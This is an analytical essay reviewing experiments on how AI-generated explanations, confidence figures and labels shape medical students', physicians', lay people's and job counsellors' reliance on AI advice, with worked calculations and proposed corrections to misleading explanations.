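The 257 students were in their fourth to sixth year at a medical school in Hubei, China. Each worked through 15 written cases from a bank of exam questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case listed five drugs, one of which was correct. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then predicted how much the AI's advice would sharpen their estimates, saw the advice and divided the points again.

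The advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which chose the correct drug for 73.4% of the questions in the bank. The students averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions without help. Khanna and colleagues randomly assigned the students to one of four versions of the advice. The advice named either one drug or two drugs with a probability for each, and came with or without an explanation.

One case concerned a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack and had abnormal levels of fats in his blood. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the correct answer and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation compared the man's test results with the recommended levels, then gave a short causal chain: atorvastatin blocks a named enzyme, lowers LDL cholesterol and improves the outlook for such patients. The 70% is case confidence. Students saw no success rate, because the message did not include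 the number of patients who had benefited from the drug.

### What explanations did to right and wrong advice

Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that a student finally gave to the correct drug.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Because the AI was right in about 73% of decisions, the net effect was positive:

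0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

A regression that allows for differences between students gives similar effects of 6.0 and −4.4 points. The abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, but the draft's table has 6.3 and 4.9. The abstract's figures would also give a net gain of only 1.9 points, not the 3.2 that the draft reports.

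If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time (4.9 divided by 11.2). With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the net gain would be 5.2 points. But all errors count equally in an average, and a hospital might reasonably care more about a few dangerous prescriptions than about many small improvements.

The students' first answers show where the gains and losses came from. The table gives the average probability the students assigned to the correct drug before and after the advice.

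| First answer | AI | Before advice | After advice alone | After advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped students abandon wrong answers but also made them abandon right ones, by about 14 points in each case. In the terms used for the hotel-review experiment, relative AI reliance rose while relative self-reliance fell. Most of the harm came from the recommendation itself, since students who began with the right answer lost 44 points of probability after wrong advice with no explanation.

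The net effect was positive because the AI had more chances to correct students' mistakes than to mislead them. The averages imply that in every 100 decisions, the AI could correct a student's mistake in about 28 and lead a student to abandon a right answer in only about 8. An experienced doctor makes fewer mistakes, so the AI would have fewer chances to help and more chances to mislead. For a doctor as accurate as the AI, the two situations would be equally common, and effects of the same size would roughly cancel out.

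Greater reliance on the AI could explain nearly the whole result, even if the explanations did not improve students' ability to tell good advice from bad. If the students without explanations had moved halfway from their final answers to always accepting the AI's choice, their accuracy would have been 93.7% when the AI was right and 7.2% when it was wrong. Students with explanations reached 93.7% and 9.4%, and the small advantage on wrong advice could be due to chance. A student who always copied the AI would have averaged about 73%, slightly more than any of the four groups.

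### How an explanation inflates the AI's apparent accuracy

Khanna and colleagues account for these results with a model based on Bayes' rule. Take a student who has no idea which of the five drugs is correct and gives each 20%, which is odds of 0.25. An AI that is right 73% of the time recommends drug B. If its errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, it would recommend B with probability 0.73 when B is correct and 0.27/4 when another drug is. So:

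odds on B after the advice = 0.25 × 0.73 / (0.27/4) = 2.7

Odds of 2.7 correspond to a probability of 73%, as they should for a student who has nothing but the AI to go on. In the model, a persuasive explanation multiplies these odds again, by a factor of

exp(λ × q)

where q is how good the explanation seems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly good explanations sway the student. If the factor is 2, the odds rise to 5.4 and the probability to 84%. The student now behaves as if the AI were right 84% of the time.

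Such a factor would be reasonable if right recommendations came with better explanations than wrong ones. This seems to happen between people. Khanna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Graeber and colleagues, which found that explanations favoured the spread of accurate information, partly because people gave richer explanations for correct answers. A language model can write fluent reasons for whichever drug it picks, so in the model of persuasion, q is assumed to be the same on average for right and wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues did not have doctors rate the explanations to test this assumption, but the students' behaviour fits it.

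The researchers also ran the calculation backwards. From each student's estimates before and after the advice, they worked out how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the change. For a student who moves from 30% to 85%, their formula gives an implied accuracy of 77%. (The paper's own account of this example says about 85%, apparently by mistake.)

| Implied accuracy of the AI | Without explanation | With explanation |
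|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| All cases, calculated from the rows above | 82% | 86% |

According to the abstract, students treated the explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was (88.2% versus 73%). But that figure covers only the cases in which the AI was right. Over all cases, students overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 9 points when they saw only its recommendation and by about 13 when they also saw its reasons, so the explanations were responsible for only about 4 of those 13 points.

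Even these figures depend on a simple benchmark, which uses 73% as the AI's accuracy on every question. A student who recognises an easy question has good reason to expect the AI to do better than that, so a high implied accuracy in cases where the AI was right isn't necessarily a mistake. The benchmark also treats the student and the AI as independent. If the same misleading detail fools both, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

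Khanna and colleagues also claim that explanations impaired students' ability to tell right advice from wrong. Explanations increased the overall change in students' estimates by 0.084 after wrong advice and only 0.030 after right advice, on a scale from 0 to about 1.4. However, students more often agreed with right advice from the start, so they had less room to move. Explanations raised implied accuracy, which takes the starting point into account, by about the same amount for right and wrong advice. There is therefore better evidence that explanations increased reliance on both than that they made students worse at telling them apart.

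Students' expectations were a poor guide to the effect. Before seeing any advice, they predicted how concentrated their estimates would become, on a scale from 0 (learning nothing) to 1 (learning the answer for certain). In cases where the AI turned out to be right, those about to receive explanations expected 0.82 and the others expected 0.78. After wrong advice, explanations also made students more certain of their final estimates.

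### Whether a stated accuracy figure corrected the inflation

Every student was told in the instructions that the AI's accuracy was above 70% and that its suggestions might be wrong, but students still overestimated the AI. The warning may have reduced the overestimation, but the experiment had no comparison group that received no accuracy figure, so it cannot show whether such figures protect people from persuasive explanations.

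The wording "above 70%" was also a weak test because it only sets a minimum, so a student who believed that the AI was right 86% of the time was not contradicting it. It would have been more informative to tell students that the AI was right on 73 of 100 similar questions. Researchers could test this by giving half of the students that figure and half no figure, with and without explanations. If the figure corrects the inflation, explanations should raise implied accuracy less among the students who were given it.

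According to the instructions, students would also see the correct answer at the end of each case, and the AI would typically make about four errors in 15 cases. Such feedback may have helped players in the mushroom experiment, but it did not prevent over-reliance here, perhaps because four errors are too few to estimate an AI's accuracy from.

The versions with two drugs and their probabilities test whether case confidence helps.

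| Advice | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

After wrong advice, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points when they also saw probabilities and by 3.1 points when they didn't. The standard errors are 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that probabilities made the harm from explanations worse, and suggest that an explanation turns an uncertain forecast into a convincing story. But students who saw both still did better after wrong advice than students who saw explanations alone, 11.6% against 7.3%. Probabilities had raised scores after wrong advice, which left more room for explanations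 to lower them.

Students who saw probabilities also gave less weight to correct advice. Across all cases, students scored 70.4% with both the explanation and probabilities, and 72.1% with the explanation alone. Adding probabilities thus made students more cautious in general without making them more accurate.

Students could learn almost nothing from the AI's stated confidence about which recommendations to doubt. In the roughly half of cases where its confidence was highest, the AI was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% overall. A well-calibrated system might have produced a different result.

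### Withholding explanations from some users

If explanations sometimes do harm, a system could show them selectively. Khanna and colleagues estimate that accuracy would rise by 3.3 points if everyone always received explanations, by 4.4 if explanations were shown only when the AI's confidence was high, and by 4.7 if only less competent doctors received them. They recommend that regulators allow selective policies instead of requiring explanations for everyone.

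The comparison seems to be mistaken because the gains of 4.4 and 4.7 points appear to be averages among only those who would still receive explanations. The AI was confident in 52% of cases, and the less competent group was half of the sample. If those who get no explanation gain nothing, both policies would add about 2.3 points on average across everyone, less than giving explanations to all. The dollar estimates are also unreliable. The paper reports a value of $1.82 billion a year for universal explanations, but its own inputs of 500 million diagnoses, 3.3 points and $11,000 per error give about $182 billion.

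Explanations seem to have hurt one group overall. Students whose first answers were relatively accurate but uncertain gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice, a net loss of 0.7. Students who were inaccurate but confident had a net gain of 9.9 points. A capable but hesitant person would plausibly be easy to talk out of a right answer. But this analysis was exploratory, and the more formal tests did not reliably show that competent students suffered more from wrong advice. A hospital would also need a way to identify such doctors, since hesitation alone would not distinguish them from colleagues who had good reason to be uncertain.

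### Skin lesions judged by the public and by physicians

Medical training might protect people from explanations that mislead a novice. Xu, Hu and colleagues studied both members of the public and primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Participants saw one of four displays: the AI's verdict with its confidence, a heat map of the areas that influenced it, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can also read images. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the AI's help.

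| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. With every display, a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 1.7 times as much as a right one raised it. We would expect this if the displays changed how much people relied on the AI but not how well they chose when to rely on it. Compared with the bare verdict, the written explanation raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, the explanation would improve average accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, compared with 44% for the medical students.

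The written explanations seldom described features that were not there. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. This may have been accurate, but it could not settle the diagnosis, because harmless moles can be irregular too. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, the advantage of text over heat maps and similar images was clearest among explanations they had rated poor. Vague explanations give readers little to check or dispute, and MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay participants found vague or generic ones more convincing.

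The second experiment gave 153 physicians a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with help from a list of 445 skin diseases. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a gain of 25.8 points with the verdict alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice did not mislead physicians as it had the public, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient.

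The physicians' resilience may come partly from the task, because people who are right one time in nine have few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Similarly, explanations of wrong advice did the medical students little harm when their first answer was already wrong. Xu and colleagues say that their two experiments are not directly comparable, and they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of training from that of task difficulty. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, summarises the result as an effect that fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

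According to DHInsights, written explanations did not reliably make physicians more accurate, but they did bring physicians' confidence closer in line with whether they were right. A doctor who recognizes that she might be wrong can order a test or consult a colleague. Among the public, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Explanations can also combine text with marks on the image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists reported more trust in an AI that did this than in one that gave no explanation, and more confidence in the diagnoses they made with it. These increases do not show that combining text and marks is better than using either alone, or that the dermatologists could spot the AI's mistakes.

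### Explanations that make advice cheaper to check

Defenders of explanations can reply that the problem is the kind of explanation given. People accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes time and effort, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes errors quick to find, but not if it only adds plausible text.

Checking is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

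chance that the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × harm avoided > cost of checking

The medical students had little to gain from checking the AI's advice. The researchers paid up to 2 yuan for each final estimate. A student who put 100% on the AI's choice earned 2 yuan if it was right and nothing if it was wrong, or about 1.47 yuan on average. Perfect checking would have added about half a yuan (roughly seven US cents), which is less than the local minimum wage for a minute and a half of work. Accurate estimates also increased a donation to patients, but those donations averaged another half yuan per decision. Doctors have far stronger reasons to avoid a wrong prescription, though they may also have less time to check.

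An explanation can reduce the effort of checking advice by pointing to the fact that matters, but it also lowers the apparent benefit of checking if it makes the AI seem more accurate. The students' behaviour implied that they put the chance of error at 18% for unexplained advice and 14% for explained advice. The perceived benefit of checking would then fall by about a fifth, so an explanation would have to reduce the effort by more than that to make people check more often.

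Whether an explanation helps a reader spot wrong advice depends on what it lets the reader check. The explanation for atorvastatin listed the patient's test results, which a student could compare with the case description in a few seconds. That would reveal a copying error but not a poor choice of drug. Even if the results were correct and atorvastatin lowered cholesterol, another drug could still be better. To spot that mistake, the student needs to know what would make the other drug better.

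A causal chain can make this kind of checking quick if one of its steps depends on a fact in the patient's record. The causal chain for drug A, for example, lets a doctor reject the recommendation almost at once if the record already shows a negative test for bacteria. If nobody has done the test, she has nothing to check the chain against, and it may just make the drug sound right. A success rate is usually harder to check from a single patient's record, because the doctor would have to look up where the figure came from.

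### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to limit over-reliance is to make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that features that do this, called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance.

Xu and colleagues tested whether order matters by randomly assigning participants to give a diagnosis either before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. To keep the effort similar, both groups answered twice, with those who saw the suggestion first reconsidering their diagnosis after it had disappeared from the screen. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports the study's recommendation that systems ask users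 for an initial hypothesis before showing them the AI's output.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice gives only limited protection against wrong advice. All 257 medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study answered before seeing each recommendation, with money at stake on that first answer. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they cut the probability they had given the correct drug by more than half, even when the AI gave no explanation. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so the students might have done even worse in that order.

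A system can use a user's first answer to detect disagreement, which is where explanations matter most. When a student and the AI both had the right drug, an explanation changed the final estimate by less than a point. A system could omit the explanation in such cases to save the doctor's time. When the two disagree, the system cannot determine which of them is right, and a longer explanation of its choice may only persuade the doctor, whether or not that choice is correct.

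The doctor might resist a bad argument better if she wrote down her reasons along with her first answer. If she had noted "probably viral" beside a decision to wait, she could see immediately that an explanation about bacterial cell walls conflicts with her assessment, and could ask which is correct. If she had written only "wait", she would have to reconstruct her reasons after reading the AI's. Neither experiment tested whether recording reasons would help, since the students gave probabilities and Xu and colleagues' participants gave diagnoses and confidence ratings.

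## An ineffective medicine with a high recovery rate: when frequencies and predictors are read as causes

The medical students who chose drugs with GPT-4o's help could see the correct answer after each case. Doctors treating real patients usually learn only whether the patient recovered. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians this weaker feedback about an invented medicine that had no effect. On average, the physicians rated it as at least moderately effective for the patients an AI had singled out, although the AI's classification was false.

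### Sixty patients with an AI label

Vinas and colleagues recruited people online who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and could treat them with a medicine still under development. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients "highly sensitive" to the medicine and 30 "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the participant saw the label, decided whether to give the medicine and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the participant rated how effective the medicine was for each type of patient, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

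The physicians had to work out the success rates from the patients they saw, without being given a rate or a causal chain to read. In both experiments the medicine had the same effect on both types of patient, so the label was wrong.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the medicine | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the medicine | 20% | 70% |
| Difference in rates (ΔP) | 0.50 | 0 |
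| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The correct rating was 50 in Experiment 1 and 0 in Experiment 2, but the ratings were barely lower in Experiment 2, where the medicine had no effect. For "highly sensitive" patients they stayed close to 70, the success rate in both experiments, as if the physicians had reported how many treated patients recovered without accounting for those who would have recovered anyway. Some may have understood "effective" this way. The scale also had no negative values, so careless answers could only raise the average above zero, but they could hardly have raised it to 67.6.

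In Experiment 1, the label did harm by leading physicians to withhold a useful medicine from patients. At the physicians' treatment rates, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who compared recovery rates by label would conclude that the AI had been right, although the whole gap came from the physicians' choices about whom to treat.

After Experiment 1, the physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average. The label's influence on their treatment decisions did not vary measurably with this rating or with their general attitude to AI, which is another sign that trust questionnaires predict reliance poorly.

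Vinas and colleagues consider a defence of the physicians. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. They had also not been told whether the AI was validated or experimental. This justifies following the label at first, but it is a weaker excuse for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. An earlier study, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, used a similar task with anonymous internet users. Vinas and colleagues report the same pattern of errors there, so medical training gave no obvious protection.

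### How treating more patients hides the comparison rate

Psychologists call the belief in a causal link that does not exist an illusion of causality. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (Chow, Goldwater and colleagues, 2024) describes the illusion as stronger when the outcome is common, so that treatment and recovery often coincide, and when people give the treatment often, which leaves them few untreated cases to compare.

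Both conditions held for the "highly sensitive" patients in Experiment 2. Multiplying the physicians' average treatment rates by the 70% recovery rate gives the outcomes that a typical physician would have seen:

| Label | Treated, recovered | Treated, not recovered | Untreated, recovered | Untreated, not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" | 16.4 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| "Lowly sensitive" | 7.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

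The typical physician saw about 16 recoveries after treatment among "highly sensitive" patients and about 8 among the others. That difference is not evidence about the medicine's effect, because the physician had treated twice as many highly sensitive patients.

The comparison rate for "highly sensitive" patients came from only six or seven untreated people. If each patient has a 70% chance of recovery, there is about a one-in-four chance that no more than three of six untreated patients recover, which would make the medicine look useful. With 19 untreated patients, the chance that half or fewer recover is only about 3%. But a small sample can make the medicine look either better or worse than it is, so sample size alone doesn't explain why the ratings were too high on average; people must also give too much weight to the recoveries that follow treatment.

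In Experiment 2, physicians who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also rated the medicine as more effective for them (a correlation of 0.57). The correlation was weaker for "highly sensitive" patients (0.23). Believing in a medicine is also a reason to prescribe it, so we can't tell from these correlations whether the belief or the prescribing came first. But Chow and colleagues found a similar link in a similar task, even after allowing for the difference in rates that each participant had seen.

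A hospital could create the same problem by following an AI's recommendations. If the AI recommends a drug for nearly every patient with a disease and the doctors comply, the hospital will soon have a precise success rate for the drug but almost no recent data on untreated patients to compare it with.

### When a useful medicine looks weak

Illusions of causality make useless treatments look good. The frequency of symptoms can also make a useful treatment look worse than an equally useful one. In *When Success Is Not Enough*, Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020) asked people to imagine they had an illness that caused headaches. Participants read a diary of 20 days without a medicine and then 20 days with it.

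In the first experiment, with 99 people, one group saw the medicine reduce headaches from 14 days in 20 to 8, and another saw it reduce them from 8 days in 20 to 2. The medicine prevented six headaches in both groups, a ΔP of −0.30 (negative because the outcome is a headache). But the group with more frequent headaches rated the medicine as clearly less effective and was more inclined to switch to another. Participants' estimates of how often headaches occurred with and without the medicine were close to the true frequencies.

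Another experiment, with 149 people, tested whether they were judging by proportions.

| Headaches in 20 days, before and during treatment | ΔP | Proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 4 | −0.60 | 75% |
| 8 to 2 | −0.30 | 75% |
| 16 to 10 | −0.30 | 37.5% |

Participants gave about the same ratings to the two medicines that removed 75% of headaches, although one prevented twice as many. They gave lower ratings to the medicine that removed 37.5%. Blanco and colleagues point out that researchers also use proportional change to measure success, so the participants were not simply wrong. But a patient deciding whether a medicine is worth its side effects needs to know how many headaches it will prevent, and a 75% reduction could mean twelve fewer headaches or six. An explanation that gives the headache rates with and without the medicine lets the reader calculate either measure.

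### One patient against a trial of a thousand

Even a clearly stated success rate can lose influence when a story about one patient appears beside it. Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, told participants about a made-up trial in which vitamin B-12 injections were 87.3% effective against chronic headaches in 1,000 patients. Some participants also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial who had no side effects but whose headaches continued after the injection.

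Jamie's story added no evidence because the trial had already counted her among its failures. Even if a reader took her for an additional patient, the success rate would fall only from 87.3% to 87.2%. Yet in the largest of the three experiments on these injections (1,539 participants), people who read her story rated the injections as less effective and were less willing to try them or give them to a child. Reading about a patient whose headaches improved did not raise ratings above those from the success rate alone. When participants read a success story and a failure story together, the success story did not consistently offset the effect of the failure story.

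Line and colleagues also tried an icon array, a picture of 100 people coloured by whether the treatment would work for them. The picture raised ratings, but Jamie's story lowered them by a similar amount with or without it. The caption described the coloured figures as people who would benefit from the injections, but participants never learned how many headaches would have cleared up without the injections, so the higher ratings weren't necessarily better.

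A fourth experiment used real anecdotes about epidurals, hormonal contraceptive coils and tests for human papillomavirus, together with detailed information for patients. The anecdotes again lowered ratings, though less for the test, and icon arrays made little difference. These anecdotes mentioned side effects and distress, so some participants may have had good reason to hesitate. In all four experiments, participants reported what they would do rather than making real medical decisions.

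An AI system that explains its advice with similar past cases could have the same effect by accident. If one of those cases is a vivid failure, a doctor may give that patient more weight than the hundred patients counted in the success rate.

### Office plants and higher salaries

People can also mistake an explanation of a model for a claim about causes in the world. Counterfactual explanations make this mistake easy because they describe a change that would have altered the prediction. If the model has learned only correlations, making that change in real life may not affect the outcome.

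Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in two experiments with 364 people in total, reported in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. Participants imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from high pay, and having an office plant is probably unrelated to pay.

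One group considered the factors without any mention of AI. A second group learned that an AI had used the factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would expect people with an office plant to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom get one to try to raise his salary.

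In the first experiment, the explanations made participants more willing to recommend such actions than the prediction alone did, but did not reliably change how well participants thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.36). The explanations therefore seem to have affected beliefs about what Tom could achieve by acting, beyond any belief that the AI had found useful predictors. Recommendations about a degree and about the sector Tom worked in did not differ reliably between groups, perhaps because people already thought these mattered.

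The second experiment replicated the result and tested a warning that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations described these correlations. Participants saw the warning on a separate page and again before the questions. It lowered their recommendations, which then did not differ reliably from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

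The researchers made up the AI and its explanations, and every explanation linked the factor to a higher salary, which a real model might not do for office plants. The warning also applied to all nine factors, and recommendations appeared lower for almost all of them, whether or not the factor was a plausible cause. If a reader stops believing that office plants raise salaries but also begins to doubt the value of a degree, the warning has helped them less than the average suggests. Marking which factors have causal evidence would be more informative.

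The same mistake could affect treatment. Suppose a system reports that it would have predicted recovery if the patient's temperature had been normal. A doctor might conclude that bringing down the fever will help, although the fever may only be a sign of how severe the infection is. The doctors who suppressed extra heartbeats with encainide and flecainide made a similar inference.

### Employment counsellors who disagreed with the chart

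A field experiment in a European public employment service shows what can happen when an explanation conflicts with what professionals believe. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) built a model that predicted whether newly unemployed people would still be out of work after a year. Counsellors saw a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, and could keep the rating or replace it. The 79 counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important, while the 77 counsellors at three other centres did not.

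The model associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors seemed to believe the opposite, since those without SHAP tended to lower the model's risk rating for college-educated people. Both could have been right about different questions. A degree may help people in general to find work, while the graduates who register at a job centre may be those it has not helped, a possibility that SHAP does not show.

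Wan and colleagues analysed 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk, and later checked who had found work. When the listed features did not include college education, counsellors who saw SHAP explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. When the features included it, the gap was 10.4 points larger.

Most of the additional loss in accuracy occurred when counsellors overruled the model. In cases where SHAP listed or would have listed college education, decisions that overruled the model were about 16 points less accurate than decisions that kept its prediction when counsellors had no chart, and about 28 points less accurate when they had one. Wan and colleagues suggest that the disputed feature distracted counsellors from other information about the person. Seeing it also made counsellors more confident when they kept the model's prediction and less confident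 when they changed it.

The experiment took place in real offices with real consequences, which is rare in studies of explanations. However, the researchers assigned whole job centres to each condition, with only three in each, so other differences between the centres could explain some of the result. They also inferred beliefs from the counsellors' decisions instead of asking the counsellors. The trial ran from October 2019 to June 2020, so the pandemic may have changed who found work.

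In Tešić and Hahn's study, participants who had no strong view about office plants moved towards the causal reading of the explanation, whereas the counsellors, who had a firm view about education, seem to have argued with it. Neither explanation indicated whether changing the feature would change the outcome.

### Correcting a misleading explanation

Suppose that an AI system recommends an invented syrup, drug B, to a patient with a chest cold:

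> Give drug B for seven days. It thins the mucus in the airways, so the patient can cough it up and breathe more easily. Seventy percent of patients who took it recovered within two weeks. This patient is highly sensitive to drug B.

This combined explanation has a label like the one in the physician study. Every statement in it except the label could be true of an ineffective drug.

The first correction is to add the recovery rate among similar patients who did not take drug B. If that rate is also 70%, ΔP is zero and the message no longer supports the recommendation.

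The reader then needs to know how many past cases there were and what kind they were. Suppose the figures come from hospital records of 30 treated and 30 untreated patients, with 21 recoveries in each group. With so few patients, the 95% range for ΔP runs from about −0.23 to 0.23. Doctors also chose who received the syrup. If they gave it mainly to sicker patients, equal recovery rates could hide a benefit. A randomised trial would keep doctors' choices from biasing the comparison, and 700 recoveries among 1,000 patients in each group would narrow the range to about −0.04 to 0.04.

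The label "highly sensitive" implies that drug B changes the outcome more in these patients than in others. To support it, the developer has to compare ΔP between the two types of patient; a high recovery rate among "highly sensitive" patients who took the drug is not enough. Suppose that the trial included 1,000 patients with each label, half of whom took the drug, and that 350 of 500 recovered in each of the four groups. ΔP would then be zero for both types of patient, and the trial would not support the label.

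The last addition is the evidence for the causal chain. Suppose drug B thins mucus in laboratory tests, but only at ten times the dose that patients take, and nobody has measured its effect in their airways. The first step of the chain may then never happen in a patient. As with the lay judges, a message that gives the chain without this fact could make the drug look better than it is.

The corrected message reverses the recommendation:

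> Do not give drug B for this chest cold. In a randomised trial of adults with chest colds, 700 of 1,000 recovered within two weeks without it and 700 of 1,000 with it. Results were the same for patients labelled "highly sensitive". Drug B thins mucus in the laboratory, but only at ten times the dose patients take.

### Whether the corrections help

Chow and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the comparison rate. They asked people to judge an invented drug that had no effect on the recovery of 40 patients. In some versions 20% of the patients recovered, and in others 80% did. Some participants first read a page explaining that clinical trials compare treated with untreated patients, and that equal chances of recovery suggest the drug has no effect. Others also assessed three claims by imaginary drug companies and received feedback on their answers.

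In the first two experiments, participants decided patient by patient whether to give the drug. Across both, the lessons lowered ratings of the drug by about 7 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Part of this reduction arose because participants who had the lesson treated fewer patients and so saw more untreated ones. Chow and colleagues attribute the whole reduction to this change, but they estimate that it accounts for 3.5 points. Their estimate of the remaining effect is 3.9 points, though this is less certain. In a third experiment, where participants could not choose whom to treat, the lessons had no clear overall benefit.

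The fourth experiment, with 386 people, presented the data in the way closest to a written explanation. Participants chose how many patients to treat, then saw on one screen how many recovered and how many did not, with and without the drug. The lesson with practice claims lowered ratings by about 11 points. The page alone lowered them by about 8, though less reliably. When 80% of patients recovered, the average rating stayed above zero even after the full lesson. Some readers of "70% with drug B and 70% without it" will probably still believe that drug B has an effect.

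Putting the untreated patients first, as the corrected message does, may help. Chow and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Blanco and Matute in which people had a weaker illusion that a useless drug worked if they first learned that most patients recover anyway. Participants in the headache study also saw all the untreated days first. When Blanco and colleagues included medicines that did nothing, participants rated them well below the effective ones, and rated them no higher when headaches were rare. None of these experiments varied only the order, so the benefit could come from seeing enough untreated cases rather than from seeing them first.

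There is less evidence for the other additions. These experiments did not vary what participants learned about a trial's size, how its patients were chosen or the evidence for each step of a causal chain. A developer could test each addition separately on recommendations for both useful and useless drugs, since a correction that makes people reject every drug would be no improvement. The test could also include a version that states the conclusion, "Drug B made no difference to recovery", so that readers do not have to subtract one rate from the other.
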